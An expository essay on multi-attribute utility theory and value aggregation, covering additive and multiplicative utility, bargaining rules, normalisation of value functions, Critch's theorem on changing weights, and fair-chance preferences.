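*u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*′) + *u*(*x*′, *y*) − *u*(*x*′, *y*′).

If we keep *x*′ and *y*′ fixed, the first term on the right depends only on *x*, the second only on *y*, and the third is constant. Utility is therefore a function of the first attribute plus a function of the second. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* extends the result to any number of attributes, without assuming that the functions are continuous.

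The functions can have any shape, so an agent can have any degree of caution about each attribute and still meet the condition. Preferences over food and water are far from meeting it. A coin toss between 1,000 of both and nothing at all gives 501 days on average, while a toss between 1,000 of food alone and 1,000 of water alone gives one day. So the agent's preferences can't be represented by adding a function of food to a function of water, whatever shapes the functions have.

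Utility independence is a weaker condition, which Keeney developed from the study of attitudes to risk in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971). One attribute is utility independent of another if the agent's preferences between lotteries over the first don't depend on the level at which the second is fixed. Food is not utility independent of water in the original example. With 3 units of water, the agent preferred 3 units of food to a 50% chance of 7, but with 10 units of water it prefers the gamble, which then gives about 3.5 days on average, against 3. Abbas describes a cancer patient for whom money is not utility independent of health, because she is neutral about financial risk when her quality of life is at its maximum but cautious when it is any lower.

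### The two-value form

If each attribute is utility independent of the other, the utility function *u* can take only a narrow range of forms. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the value functions for the two attributes, each running from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and let (1, 0) be an outcome that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second. Let *u* be 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1).

A VNM utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. Since the agent ranks lotteries over the first attribute in the same way at every level of the second, *u* must rise at a constant rate with *u*₁ whenever *u*₂ is fixed. The rate may depend on *u*₂. The same is true with the attributes swapped, and the only functions that behave like this consist of a multiple of *u*₁, a multiple of *u*₂ and a multiple of their product. The first multiple is *k*₁, the utility of (1, 0), and the second is *k*₂, the utility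 of (0, 1). Because (1, 1) has a utility of 1, the multiple of the product must be 1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂. The usual way to write this is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k*·*k*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂, with *k* = (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)/(*k*₁*k*₂).

If *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1, then *k* is 0 and the function is additive. Otherwise decision analysts call it multiplicative, because the equation is equivalent to 1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂).

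Another example from the discussion of Nisan's post fits this form. A person might want to be happy and want everyone else to be happy too, but care much less about either without the other. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.2, then *k* is 15 and

*u* = 0.2*u*₁ + 0.2*u*₂ + 0.6*u*₁*u*₂.

A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of 0.5, and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected utility of 0.2. Additive independence would require the person to be indifferent between the two tosses.

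This person has no fixed weights. Raising *u*₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to utility if *u*₂ is 0 and 0.8 if *u*₂ is 1. At (1, 0), where the person is happy and everyone else is miserable, a small gain for the others is worth four times as much as an equal gain for the person. At (0, 1), the person's gain is worth four times as much as the others'. The parent with the sweet traded happiness against promises at a single rate, but this person's rate depends on the current levels of *u*₁ and *u*₂.

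The interaction can also be negative. Someone with a bus ticket home gains little from a train ticket. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.8, the product term is −0.6*u*₁*u*₂, and the traveller prefers a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), worth 0.8, to one between (1, 1) and (0, 0), worth 0.5. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0 instead, *u* is *u*₁*u*₂, so either value is worthless without the other. Abbas suggests that health and consumption may be like this when the worst state of health is death.

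Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, explains that with three or more attributes, a few more conditions of this kind still lead to either an additive or a multiplicative function. Both functions need one value function and one constant for each attribute. Keeney used the two-attribute form for the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts, who had to balance the risk of running short against the risk of blood passing its legal lifetime. The nurse's preferences passed the test of utility independence. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* describes an application to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport.

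Fishburn and Keeney (1975) give one argument for the additive form in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*. In the example above, each unit of *u*₁ adds 0.2 + 0.6*u*₂ to utility. If *u*₂ could fall below −1/3, this amount would be negative, and the person would want to be less happy. Fishburn and Keeney show that if utility has no upper or lower limit, a function of this kind must either be additive or reverse the agent's preferences over some attribute. The function must therefore be additive if the agent always wants more of each value and things could always be better or worse for it. The argument does not apply to an agent with a best and a worst possible outcome.

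Choices among sure outcomes may not reveal an interaction. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative equation turns the product into a sum, so the person in the example ranks sure outcomes exactly as someone who adds log(1 + 3*u*₁) and log(1 + 3*u*₂) would. The two people differ only in how they rank lotteries. In 1960, Gérard Debreu proved the conditions under which an additive function can represent a ranking of sure outcomes, and *Separability*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, explains the result. With at least three attributes, and apart from a technical condition, preferences must be strongly separable, meaning that the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on the levels of the attributes on which they agree. An agent that meets these conditions may still have a VNM utility function that isn't additive.

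### Equality of results

People who care about equality care about a relation between one person's welfare and another's. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the well-being of two people, each of whom wants their own expected well-being to be as high as possible. An agent deciding for both of them has the utility function

*U* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5|*x*₁ − *x*₂|,

which is their total well-being minus half the gap between them. The gap is part of how things turn out, so *U* is a function of outcomes, and an agent that maximises its expected value obeys the VNM axioms.

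The agent can give both people 0.45 for certain, or it can toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sure option has no gap and a utility of 0.9. Either result of the toss has a total of 1 and a gap of 1, so the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. The agent chooses the sure option, although both people would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5. This choice violates the Pareto condition. The agent would also choose 0.26 each for certain over the toss.

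But it would not make one person worse off merely to reduce the gap. *U* equals half the well-being of the better-off person plus one and a half times that of the worse-off person, so it rises whenever either of them gains. If the agent subtracted more than the whole gap, it would sometimes prefer to level down. The conflict with Pareto arises only over prospects. Before the toss, both people want it to go ahead, but it will leave one of them with nothing, and the agent's utility function depends only on the outcome.

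An agent can prefer even results without its values interacting. An agent that maximised √*x*₁ + √*x*₂ would also choose 0.45 each, with a utility of about 1.34, over the toss, with an expected utility of 1. But it would be indifferent between that toss and one between (1, 1) and (0, 0), as additive independence requires, whereas the agent with the utility function *U* gives the two tosses expected utilities of 0.5 and 1, respectively. The square-root agent gives priority to people who are badly off, regardless of how well others are doing, while the agent with *U* cares about the gap between people.

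Neither agent has a reason to toss a coin for the parent's sweet, because a VNM agent never ranks a lottery between two options above both of them. Valuing equal chances for the children is different from valuing equal results.

### Redefining the values until they add

Several people in the discussion of Nisan's post replied that the hungry agent had listed the wrong values. It wants food and water only to survive, so it should replace both with "days survived". *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981) similarly recommends finding out why objectives interact, then splitting them into components or replacing them with others that interact less, which makes the utility function easier to work out.

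Abbas similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect values. For a house buyer who cares about total cost, maintenance cost matters only as part of that total, so listing both would count it twice. If the buyer also enjoyed telling friends how little the house cost to maintain, maintenance cost would belong on the list in its own right.

The reply is convincing for food and water. The agent loses nothing it cares about by giving up expected food, so it has no reason to choose a coin toss just because the toss offers more expected food and water.

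The same method works formally for the other examples. We can add a third value, −|*x*₁ − *x*₂|, to the egalitarian's list, with a weight of 0.5. *U* is then a weighted sum of three values, and the coin toss is no longer a Pareto improvement, because it is worse on the third value. The person who wants everyone to be happy together can count *u*₁*u*₂ as a value with a weight of 0.6.

*Separability* gives a principled reason for such additions. If happiness is one of a person's basic desires, more happiness should be better whenever everything else they care about stays the same. So if someone's preferences are not separable, the list of basic desires must be missing one. For example, a person who likes wine now and then, but not every day, must care about something besides whether there is wine on each day.

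I find this less persuasive as a defence of weighted sums, because an agent can want more of each value, other things being equal, and still care how the values are combined. If *u* = 0.2*u*₁ + 0.2*u*₂ + 0.6*u*₁*u*₂, for example, more of either value is always better, but additive independence fails. The argument from basic desires doesn't show that this agent's list leaves anything out.

The claim that a VNM agent's values must add also becomes empty if anything can count as a value. The agent could then list *U* as its only value, so the sum would have one term and the claim would mean only that a VNM agent has a utility function. The claim has more content if we settle the list first, and it is then true exactly when Pareto indifference holds for that list.

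The choice of which values to include can decide a substantive question. Nisan suggested that someone who cares only about total and average welfare will find it hard to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the view that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. If total welfare has any positive weight in a weighted sum, enough extra lives will outweigh any fall in the average. Giving it no weight avoids this, but then one blissful person alone is better than billions who are very slightly less happy.

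The commenter with the food example replied that a person could instead maximise arctan(total) + arctan(average). The arctangent of a positive number rises with the number but stays below 1.58. Ten people with a welfare of 10 each score about 3.03, while a population with an average welfare of 0.01 scores less than 1.59, however large it is. This is still a sum, but the values added are the arctangents. Someone has to use a weighted sum of total and average welfare only if they want the highest expected total and the highest expected average, and the theorems give no reason to want those rather than the highest expected arctangents.

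Redefinition has greater drawbacks when the values belong to different people. An agent deciding for Ann and Bob can't cross Ann off its list the way the hungry agent could cross off food. If it adds equality to the list, it will sometimes refuse a lottery that both of them want, for the sake of equality that benefits neither. An egalitarian may accept this. According to *Separability*, anyone who is not already a utilitarian should probably reject the Pareto condition, because if rights or animal suffering also matter, one option can be better than another even when everyone is indifferent between them. But once such things are on the list, Harsanyi's theorem no longer shows that the best outcome is the one with the greatest weighted sum of people's utilities.

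Whether a weighted sum is the right form for a single agent depends on what its values are like. The commenter who gave the food example came to accept that the agent in it didn't meet the theorem's conditions, and asked whether what people ordinarily think of as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's total happiness, do meet them. Another participant was "pretty sure they don't".

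## Where the weights come from

Even if the parent accepts that her values add, she still needs a weight for promises, since she would give the sweet to Alice at a weight of 0.3 and to Bob at 0.5. Harsanyi's theorem derives the weights from an agent's overall preferences, so someone who hasn't yet formed those preferences can't use it to choose weights. The Armstrong–Nisan theorem supplies weights for every Pareto-optimal policy but no reason to choose one over another.

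### Reading the weights off a decision

The Armstrong–Nisan theorem suggests a way to find weights. The agent looks along the Pareto frontier for a policy that is acceptable according to all its values, then reads the weights off the slope of the frontier at that point. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* describes the second step for several people who reach a bargain, where each person's weight can be inferred from the result alone.

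In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that the real optimising is then done before the weights exist. Even drawing the frontier takes optimisation, because the agent has to work out how much of each value it could get. Wei Dai's example was two people who want a machine to carry out a fair bargain between them. They could work out the bargain, derive weights from it and build a machine that maximises the weighted sum, but the machine would only recompute the bargain they had already worked out. It would be simpler to give the machine the bargaining rule.

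A participant in the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* made a similar point with an analogy. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, but a computation can output such a number without multiplying primes. Likewise, an agent can make choices that maximise a weighted sum without calculating one. Nisan agreed, and also agreed that the theorem doesn't help anyone work out their weights.

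The objection is strongest when the agent uses the weights only for the decision they came from. The parent could instead start with an easier case by asking how much of the children's happiness she would give up to keep a promise when nothing else was at stake. If she would give up four points of happiness for ten of promise-keeping, her weight on promises is 0.4 times her weight on happiness, and she can use that ratio in cases where she doesn't know what to do.

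Vaniver, another participant, described something similar for two people who pool their money to buy one lottery ticket. The prizes are a koala, a lemur and a macaw. Each person scores the animals without looking at the tickets on sale, and they agree on how much each person's scores count, perhaps in proportion to what each has paid. Weights chosen this way do not depend on the feasible set. They can also be approximate. In Vaniver's example, the first person slightly prefers one ticket (0.66 against 0.64) and the second strongly prefers the other (1.86 against 1.24), so the second person's favourite has the higher weighted total unless that person's weight is less than about a thirtieth of the first's.

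John Broome's view offers another answer to Wei Dai. As the philosopher Jake Nebel explains it, when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also determining which benefit is greater. On this view there is nothing wrong with making the judgement first, because the weights only record it, but they don't help someone who can't make the judgement.

### Weights that change with the options

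Wei Dai had in mind the two best-known procedures for choosing a fair bargain. Both start from a disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂), which gives the two players' utilities if they fail to agree. In a single agent, two values take the place of the players.

- The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the feasible option with the largest product of gains, (*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂).
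- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the largest gain each player could have without leaving the other below the disagreement point. It is the point on the frontier at which both players get the same fraction of their largest gain.

Abram Demski's *Comparing Utilities* lists the four conditions from which Nash derived his rule. The result must be Pareto-optimal, and it must not depend on the scale or zero point of either utility function, or on which player comes first. It must also stay the same if options the players would not have chosen are removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this last condition. Suppose two players can divide one unit of utility in any way and get nothing if they disagree. Both rules give them 0.5 each. If we rule out every division that gives the second player more than 0.5, Nash's answer stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves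 to (2/3, 1/3) because the second player's largest possible gain is now half the first's.

At Nash's solution, each player's implied weight is inversely proportional to that player's gain. (If a small trade raised one gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other, the product would still be rising.) Consider an agent with two values, a disagreement point of (0, 0) and two possible menus:

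- On the first menu, *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. Nash's solution is (0.5, 0.5), which implies weights of 1:1.
- On the second menu, *x*₁/4 + *x*₂ = 1, so the agent could have up to four units of the first value or one of the second. Nash's solution is (2, 0.5), which implies weights of 1:4.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the same two points. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that the two rules coincide when the frontier is completely flat. Under either rule, a unit of the second value is worth one unit of the first on one menu and four on the other. No fixed weights would select both points, since a ratio of 1:1 selects (4, 0) on the second menu and 1:4 selects (0, 1) on the first. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a whole class of bargaining rules, with Nash's as an extreme case, that calculate a new set of weights for each outcome. Peitler's *Rational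 Bargaining* (2023) shows that neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be interpreted as the choices of an agent that obeys the VNM axioms.

The disagreement point also affects the weights. In Vaniver's example, the second person scores 1 if the two buy no ticket. If the first person would then score 0, the second person's favourite ticket has the larger product of gains, about 0.55 against 0.16. But if the first person could spend the money on something else worth 0.635 to them, they have little to gain from either ticket, and their favourite wins, with a product of 0.006 against 0.004.

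A disagreement point is hard to define for a single agent. The parent will do something with the sweet whatever happens, so no obvious outcome counts as a failure to agree between her concern for happiness and her concern for promises. Vaniver also worried that if such rules were used in ethics, and disagreement meant that everybody dies, the weights would favour whoever minds that outcome least.

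### Planning for more than one menu

Nisan's reply to Wei Dai, that an agent can choose a single policy covering every situation it may meet, also applies to bargaining rules. Suppose the two menus above are equally likely. An agent that applies the Nash rule to each menu separately expects the average of (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5), which is (1.25, 0.5). If it instead plans to take (0, 1) from the first menu and (3.6, 0.1) from the second, it expects (1.8, 0.55), which is better on both values.

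The plan works because gaining a unit of the second value means giving up one unit of the first value on the first menu, but four on the second menu. The plan also maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the first value and 4 on the second. On the first menu, this sum is highest at (0, 1). On the second, every point on the frontier has the same weighted sum, so the agent can take (3.6, 0.1).

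A commenter on AlexMennen's post found the same fault in a rule that always maximises the lower of two people's utilities. Suppose the outcomes *A*, *B* and *C* give the two people utilities of (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0), and the choice is equally likely to be between *A* and *B* or between *B* and *C*. The rule selects *B* in both cases, so each person's expected utility is 1. Maximising the sum selects *A* in the first case and *C* in the second, so each person's expected utility is 2.

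Wei Dai replied that the agent could apply its bargaining rule once, to the whole plan. The result would be Pareto-optimal, and some fixed weights would match it, but those weights would depend on how likely the agent thought each menu was. The table shows Nash's solution for the whole plan at three different probabilities.

| Chance of second menu | Choice on first menu | Choice on second menu | Expected scores | Implied weights |
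|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.28, 0.72) | (4, 0) | (0.65, 0.65) | 1:1 |
| 50% | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (2, 0.5) | any ratio from 1:4 to 1:1 |
| 90% | (0, 1) | (2.22, 0.44) | (2, 0.5) | 1:4 |

Three agents with the same values and bargaining rule can therefore have different weights, and choose differently from the same menu, only because their expectations differed. The weights depend on both values and beliefs. One participant who shared Wei Dai's concern thought people who didn't understand the proof were likely to miss this.

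Other probabilities would have led to different weights, but this may seem not to matter, since a real agent has only one set of probabilities. Wei Dai's answer was that Pareto optimality alone gives an agent no reason to switch to expected utility maximisation, because a bargaining rule applied to the whole plan is also Pareto-optimal. That seems right, but the example of the two menus is still a reason not to apply such a rule to one menu at a time, since an agent that can plan ahead and does not do so may end up with less of everything it values.

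### Putting the values on a common scale

The weights could also come from the value functions themselves. Since the units of a VNM utility function are arbitrary, we can normalise the value functions, rescaling each by some standard rule, and then add the results with equal weights. Range normalisation rescales each function so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. Variance normalisation rescales it so that its standard deviation is 1, so the options typically lie about one unit from the average.

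The two rules can give different results. Suppose the parent has promised the children a visit to their grandmother on Saturday but is now considering six plans.

| Plan | Happiness | Promise | Total, by range | Total, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funfair | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Cinema | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Park | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Grandmother, then games | 3 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Grandmother, then a film | 3 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
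| Grandmother, then homework | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both values have a range of 10, so range normalisation weights them equally, and on those weights the parent should keep her promise. But the standard deviation is 3 for happiness and 5 for the promise, because each plan either keeps the promise or breaks it, while most plans score near the middle for happiness. Variance normalisation divides each value's scores by its standard deviation, which gives happiness more weight, and the parent should then choose the funfair.

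MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for normalizing utility functions by their variance in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. They write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true and weight each theory by their credence, or degree of belief, in it. They suggest more tentatively that the method could help a government weigh, say, people's welfare against the environment.

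One argument against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family from a murderer by lying, but according to the absolutist theory, lying is as bad as anything can be. Range normalisation therefore makes lying as bad as going from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom, and even 1% of that outweighs the lives of her family. Under this method, she should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces the influence of theories that put almost every option at one extreme or the other.

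MacAskill and colleagues want theories in which someone has equal credence to have equal "say". One of their two ways of making this precise treats a theory's scores for the options as the coordinates of a point. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so a theory's say is its distance from the nearest such point. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports range normalisation.

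The second way resembles measures of voting power. It requires that, for every theory, a tiny increase in someone's credence in that theory improve their decisions by the same expected amount, as measured by that theory. Under assumptions that amount to not knowing in advance which options or theories will matter, only variance normalisation meets this requirement.

Stuart Armstrong worked with the three on these methods but was not convinced that variance was best. In *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison*, he points out that variance normalisation can change when an agent lists the same option twice, which can reverse the parent's decision. If she lists going to the funfair by bus and by car as separate plans, equally good by both values, the standard deviations become about 3.48 and 4.95. The funfair then scores 2.87 and the best visits to the grandmother 2.88, so she should now keep her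 promise. Range normalisation is unaffected by duplicates, and Armstrong found that this "dumbest" method had the best formal properties.

Axiomatic arguments also support range normalisation. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining people's preferences, and show that the only rule satisfying the weakened conditions is to scale each person's VNM utility to run from 0 to 1 and add the results. Peitler derives the same kind of rule for bargaining from several standard axioms and the requirement that randomising between actions should never make the players strictly better or worse off.

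Armstrong at first preferred a method that sets the distance between the best policy and the average policy to 1. According to *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison: Examples*, this distance is the utility that an agent that knew nothing about its utility function would give up to learn it, since otherwise it could only act at random. But an average over all policies changes when the agent lists an option twice, and it includes policies that are bad by every value.

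*Best Utility Normalisation Method to Date?*, a later post by Armstrong, replaces the average policy with a "random dictator", which picks one of the value functions at random and follows the best policy for it. Each function is then scaled so that its own best policy scores one unit more than the random dictator. For the parent, the random dictator is a coin toss between the funfair, at (10, 0), and one of the better visits, at (3, 10). Its expected scores are 6.5 for happiness and 5 for the promise, which are 3.5 and 5 below the best possible. When she divides her scores by these shortfalls, the funfair and the visit both total about 2.86. With two equally likely value functions, the best policy for one always ties with the best policy for the other, so the method singles out one policy only if some compromise beats both.

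Armstrong noticed that the method also counts probabilities twice. Suppose someone has 90% credence in one value function and 10% in another, and that the best policy for each is the worst for the other. The random dictator picks the first function's best policy 90% of the time, so on average it falls short of that function's maximum by only a tenth of its range. The normalisation therefore multiplies the function by ten, and the person then weights it by 90% as well. The final weights are in a ratio of 81:1, although the credences are in a ratio of 9:1. Similar value functions also increase one another's weights. If nine functions roughly agree and a tenth does not, the random dictator usually picks a policy that scores well on all nine, so the normalisation scales them up more.

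Whichever statistic an agent uses, it must also decide which options to include. If it normalises separately for each decision, its choices can go in a circle. Suppose an agent gives three values weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after normalising. The first value ranks *Z* above *Y* above *X*, the second ranks *X* above *Z* above *Y*, and the third ranks *Y* above *X* above *Z*. When there are only two options, any statistical method gives every value the same difference in utility between them, so the agent adds up the weights on each side. It chooses *Y* over *X* by 0.7 to 0.3, *Z* over *Y* by 0.7 to 0.3, and *X* over *Z* by 0.6 to 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise across all the decisions the agent might face. This also allows a decision to matter more for one theory than for another. A lie, for example, might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian.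 But the agent then needs probabilities for all those decisions, so its weights depend on its beliefs, as Wei Dai said of bargaining.

Normalisation replaces the question of how much each value matters with the question of which values should count equally. This is a natural question for moral theories, because a person's credences can supply the rest of the weighting. For the parent, it isn't obvious why happiness and promises should count equally on any scale, and the resulting weights depend on how she divides up her list. If she split happiness into Alice's and Bob's and counted all three values equally, promises would generally count for less. Normalisation is more useful as a default for someone who has no view about the trade-off than as a way to correct someone who does.

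### Weights and changing beliefs

After the discussion, Nisan added a note to *A fungibility theorem* saying that a policy that looks like a Pareto improvement today might not have looked like one yesterday. The earlier example of an agent that cares about its own welfare and its family's shows how this can happen. The agent chose (0, 1) over (3, 0) and (1, 0) over (0, 2). If it weighted its own welfare and its family's equally, it would reverse both choices.

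Suppose that on Monday the agent expects to face just one of these choices and thinks the two equally likely. Its present habits give it an expected (0.5, 0.5), and the new weight would give it (1.5, 1), which is better on both values. On Tuesday it learns that the first choice has a 90% chance. Its habits now give it (0.1, 0.9) and the new weight (2.7, 0.2), so the change would leave its family worse off. Any weight between ½ and 3 would have been an improvement on Monday, but by Tuesday only a weight of exactly 3 is, and only if the agent breaks the tie in the first choice with a suitably biased coin.

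Nisan did not know whether an agent should choose weights using its present or past beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues favour the beliefs the agent had before it saw any evidence, because those never change. If the weights depended on its present beliefs, the agent might have to choose an option knowing that it would then wish it had chosen another.

Fixing the weights early also has a drawback. A commenter on *Best Utility Normalisation Method to Date?* considered someone who gives some weight to total utilitarianism but does not know how many people the universe can support. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that it can support a million times as many people as it appears to, and that the stakes for total utilitarianism grow in proportion. They normalise so that the expected stakes are 1. If they then learn that the universe is large, the stakes rise to about 100, and they should put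 nearly all their effort into increasing total welfare. If they learn that it is small, the stakes fall to about 0.0001, and they should put in almost none. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but he was not satisfied with this and noted that it would give total utilitarianism less weight in larger universes.

When an agent acts for people who disagree about the facts, even a policy chosen at the start may have to change their weights as evidence comes in. Andrew Critch proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Two players with different utility functions and different beliefs build a machine to act for them, and each knows what the other believes. Critch showed that the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that, after any series of observations *o*, the machine chooses the action that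 maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[*U*₂].

P₁(*o*) is the probability of those observations under the first player's beliefs, given the machine's earlier actions, and E₁[*U*₁] is the utility that the first player would now expect from the action. The second player's terms are defined the same way. Each player's weight is therefore multiplied by a measure of how well that player predicted what the machine saw.

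In the proof, Critch imagines that a coin with probabilities *w*₁ and *w*₂ has decided which player is right about the world, and that the machine should serve that player. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two players if and only if it is the best policy in this situation for some choice of *w*₁ and *w*₂. As the machine makes observations, it updates its probabilities for how the coin landed, and these probabilities act as the players' weights.

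In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two people. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each person has an expected utility of 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they shift to 9:1 in favour of the person who predicted red. Giving that person the whole cake then yields a weighted sum of 9 × 30 = 270, while sharing it yields 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. A robot whose weights never changed would either share the cake or favour the same person whatever it saw, so at least one person would have an expected utility below 27.

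The policy is in effect a bet, and both people want it only because they disagree. Whatever the real chance of red, their expected utilities total 30 under the bet and 40 if they share. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) describes a general version of this problem, which the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. People may all prefer the same option only because their differences in belief cancel out their differences in utility. Critch's theorem shows what a machine must do to satisfy the Pareto condition as each player judges it, but examples like the cake give reason to doubt that condition when people disagree about the facts.

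The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a machine that served only one player would still be Pareto-optimal, though the other player would be unlikely to agree to build it.

For an agent with one set of beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes. Critch derives Harsanyi's formula from this case. New evidence may change which option the parent thinks will make the children happier, but the theorem gives her no reason to change how much weight she gives happiness relative to promises.

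The theorem would apply to a single person only if each of their values came with its own beliefs. For example, someone might be torn between two outlooks, each with its own beliefs about the world and its own values. Critch suggests that if people act roughly like such a mixture, moving towards the outlook whose predictions are more accurate might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

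## Why a preference for fair chances breaks the independence axiom

Whatever weights the parent chooses, a weighted sum scores the coin toss as the average of its two results, so she cannot strictly prefer the toss to both outright gifts. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, turned this into an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. In his example, a government has one indivisible good, and two people have equal claims to it. The government can give the good to the first person outright or hold a draw with equal odds. Many people think the draw is strictly better because it gives both people a fair chance.

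*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) moves the case to a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Let *A* be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and *B* the outcome in which Bob does. Someone with a fair-chance preference finds *A* and *B* equally good but strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them to either. This preference violates the independence axiom.

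### Two routes to the contradiction

Suppose an agent obeys the independence axiom and has a fair-chance preference:

1. ½*A* + ½*B* ≻ *A*, because the agent prefers the toss to giving Ann the kidney.
2. ½*A* + ½*B* ≻ ½*A* + ½*A*, because an even chance of *A* or *A* is simply *A*.
3. *B* ≻ *A*, because both sides of line 2 contain a half chance of *A*, and independence lets us remove it.

But the agent finds *A* and *B* equally good. Its preference for the toss over *B* leads by the same steps to *A* ≻ *B*, so the agent would have to prefer *A* to *B* and also *B* to *A*.

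No utility function over the two outcomes can express the preference either, because the toss always scores the average of their utilities. Raising one utility doesn't help. If *u*(*A*) is 10 and *u*(*B*) is 12, the toss scores 11, which is more than giving the kidney to Ann but less than giving it to Bob.

People who sympathise with the choices in Allais's example may be ready to give up independence anyway. That is not enough to make room for the fair-chance preference, because it also violates a condition called state dominance. If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, state dominance requires the first option to be at least as good overall. Bradley and Stefánsson set out the choice like this:

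| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Unfair | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

The two options have the same outcome if the coin lands heads, and different but equally good outcomes if it lands tails. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other in both states, so by state dominance they are equally good overall. This argument doesn't depend on the coin's probabilities, so it also applies to a biased coin.

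Some well-known alternatives to expected utility theory keep state dominance. In rank-dependent utility theory, which permits Allais's choices, the value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome plus the possible improvements in utility over that outcome, each multiplied by a transformed probability. If *A* and *B* both have a utility of 10, the worst outcome of the toss also has a utility of 10, and no improvement is possible. The toss is therefore worth 10, the same as *A* or *B*, however the theory transforms the probability of ½.

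Stefánsson's *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (2023) argues that we should reject state dominance for choices that affect several people, whatever we think of coin tosses. Suppose Ann likes taking risks with her own well-being and Bell dislikes it. One option gives Ann an even chance of 30 or 70 units of well-being and Bell 50 for certain. The other swaps their positions. In each state, the two options give the same pair of well-being levels and differ only in who gets which. If it doesn't matter who has which level, state dominance requires a planner to be indifferent between the options, even though both women prefer the first.

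The argument assumes that we can measure well-being separately from people's attitudes to risk. Someone who measures well-being by VNM utility would deny that Ann could like risks to her well-being, since a VNM agent always values a lottery at its expected utility. So Sen's dispute with Harsanyi about what the utility numbers measure matters here too. Stefánsson allows that state dominance may be a sound rule for one person's private choices.

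### Risk, equal results and ties

Aversion to risk counts against the toss, so it cannot explain a preference for fair chances, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Ann and Bob both dislike risk so much that each values a half chance of the kidney only a quarter as much as the kidney itself. The toss then gives them a combined benefit worth half a kidney, whereas giving the kidney to either of them outright provides a benefit worth a whole kidney, so a planner who simply added up what each option was worth to the patients would not toss.

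Bradley and Stefánsson work out when a planner would prefer a fair chance to an outright gift. Suppose she can either give Ann $100 or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it, and she always respects unanimous preferences. If Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, the toss is as good for each of them as $50 for certain. Suppose also that the planner dislikes inequality between people's prospects, and finds $100 for Ann and nothing for Bob only as good as $40 each. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss to a certain $40, so the planner must rank the toss above $40 each, and therefore above the gift. If they disliked risk enough to value the toss at only $30, the gift would be better. When everyone has the same attitude to risk, the planner has a fair-chance preference exactly when she is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

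The inequality here is in what people can expect before the toss. The toss doesn't make the results more equal, because one patient still gets a kidney and the other doesn't.

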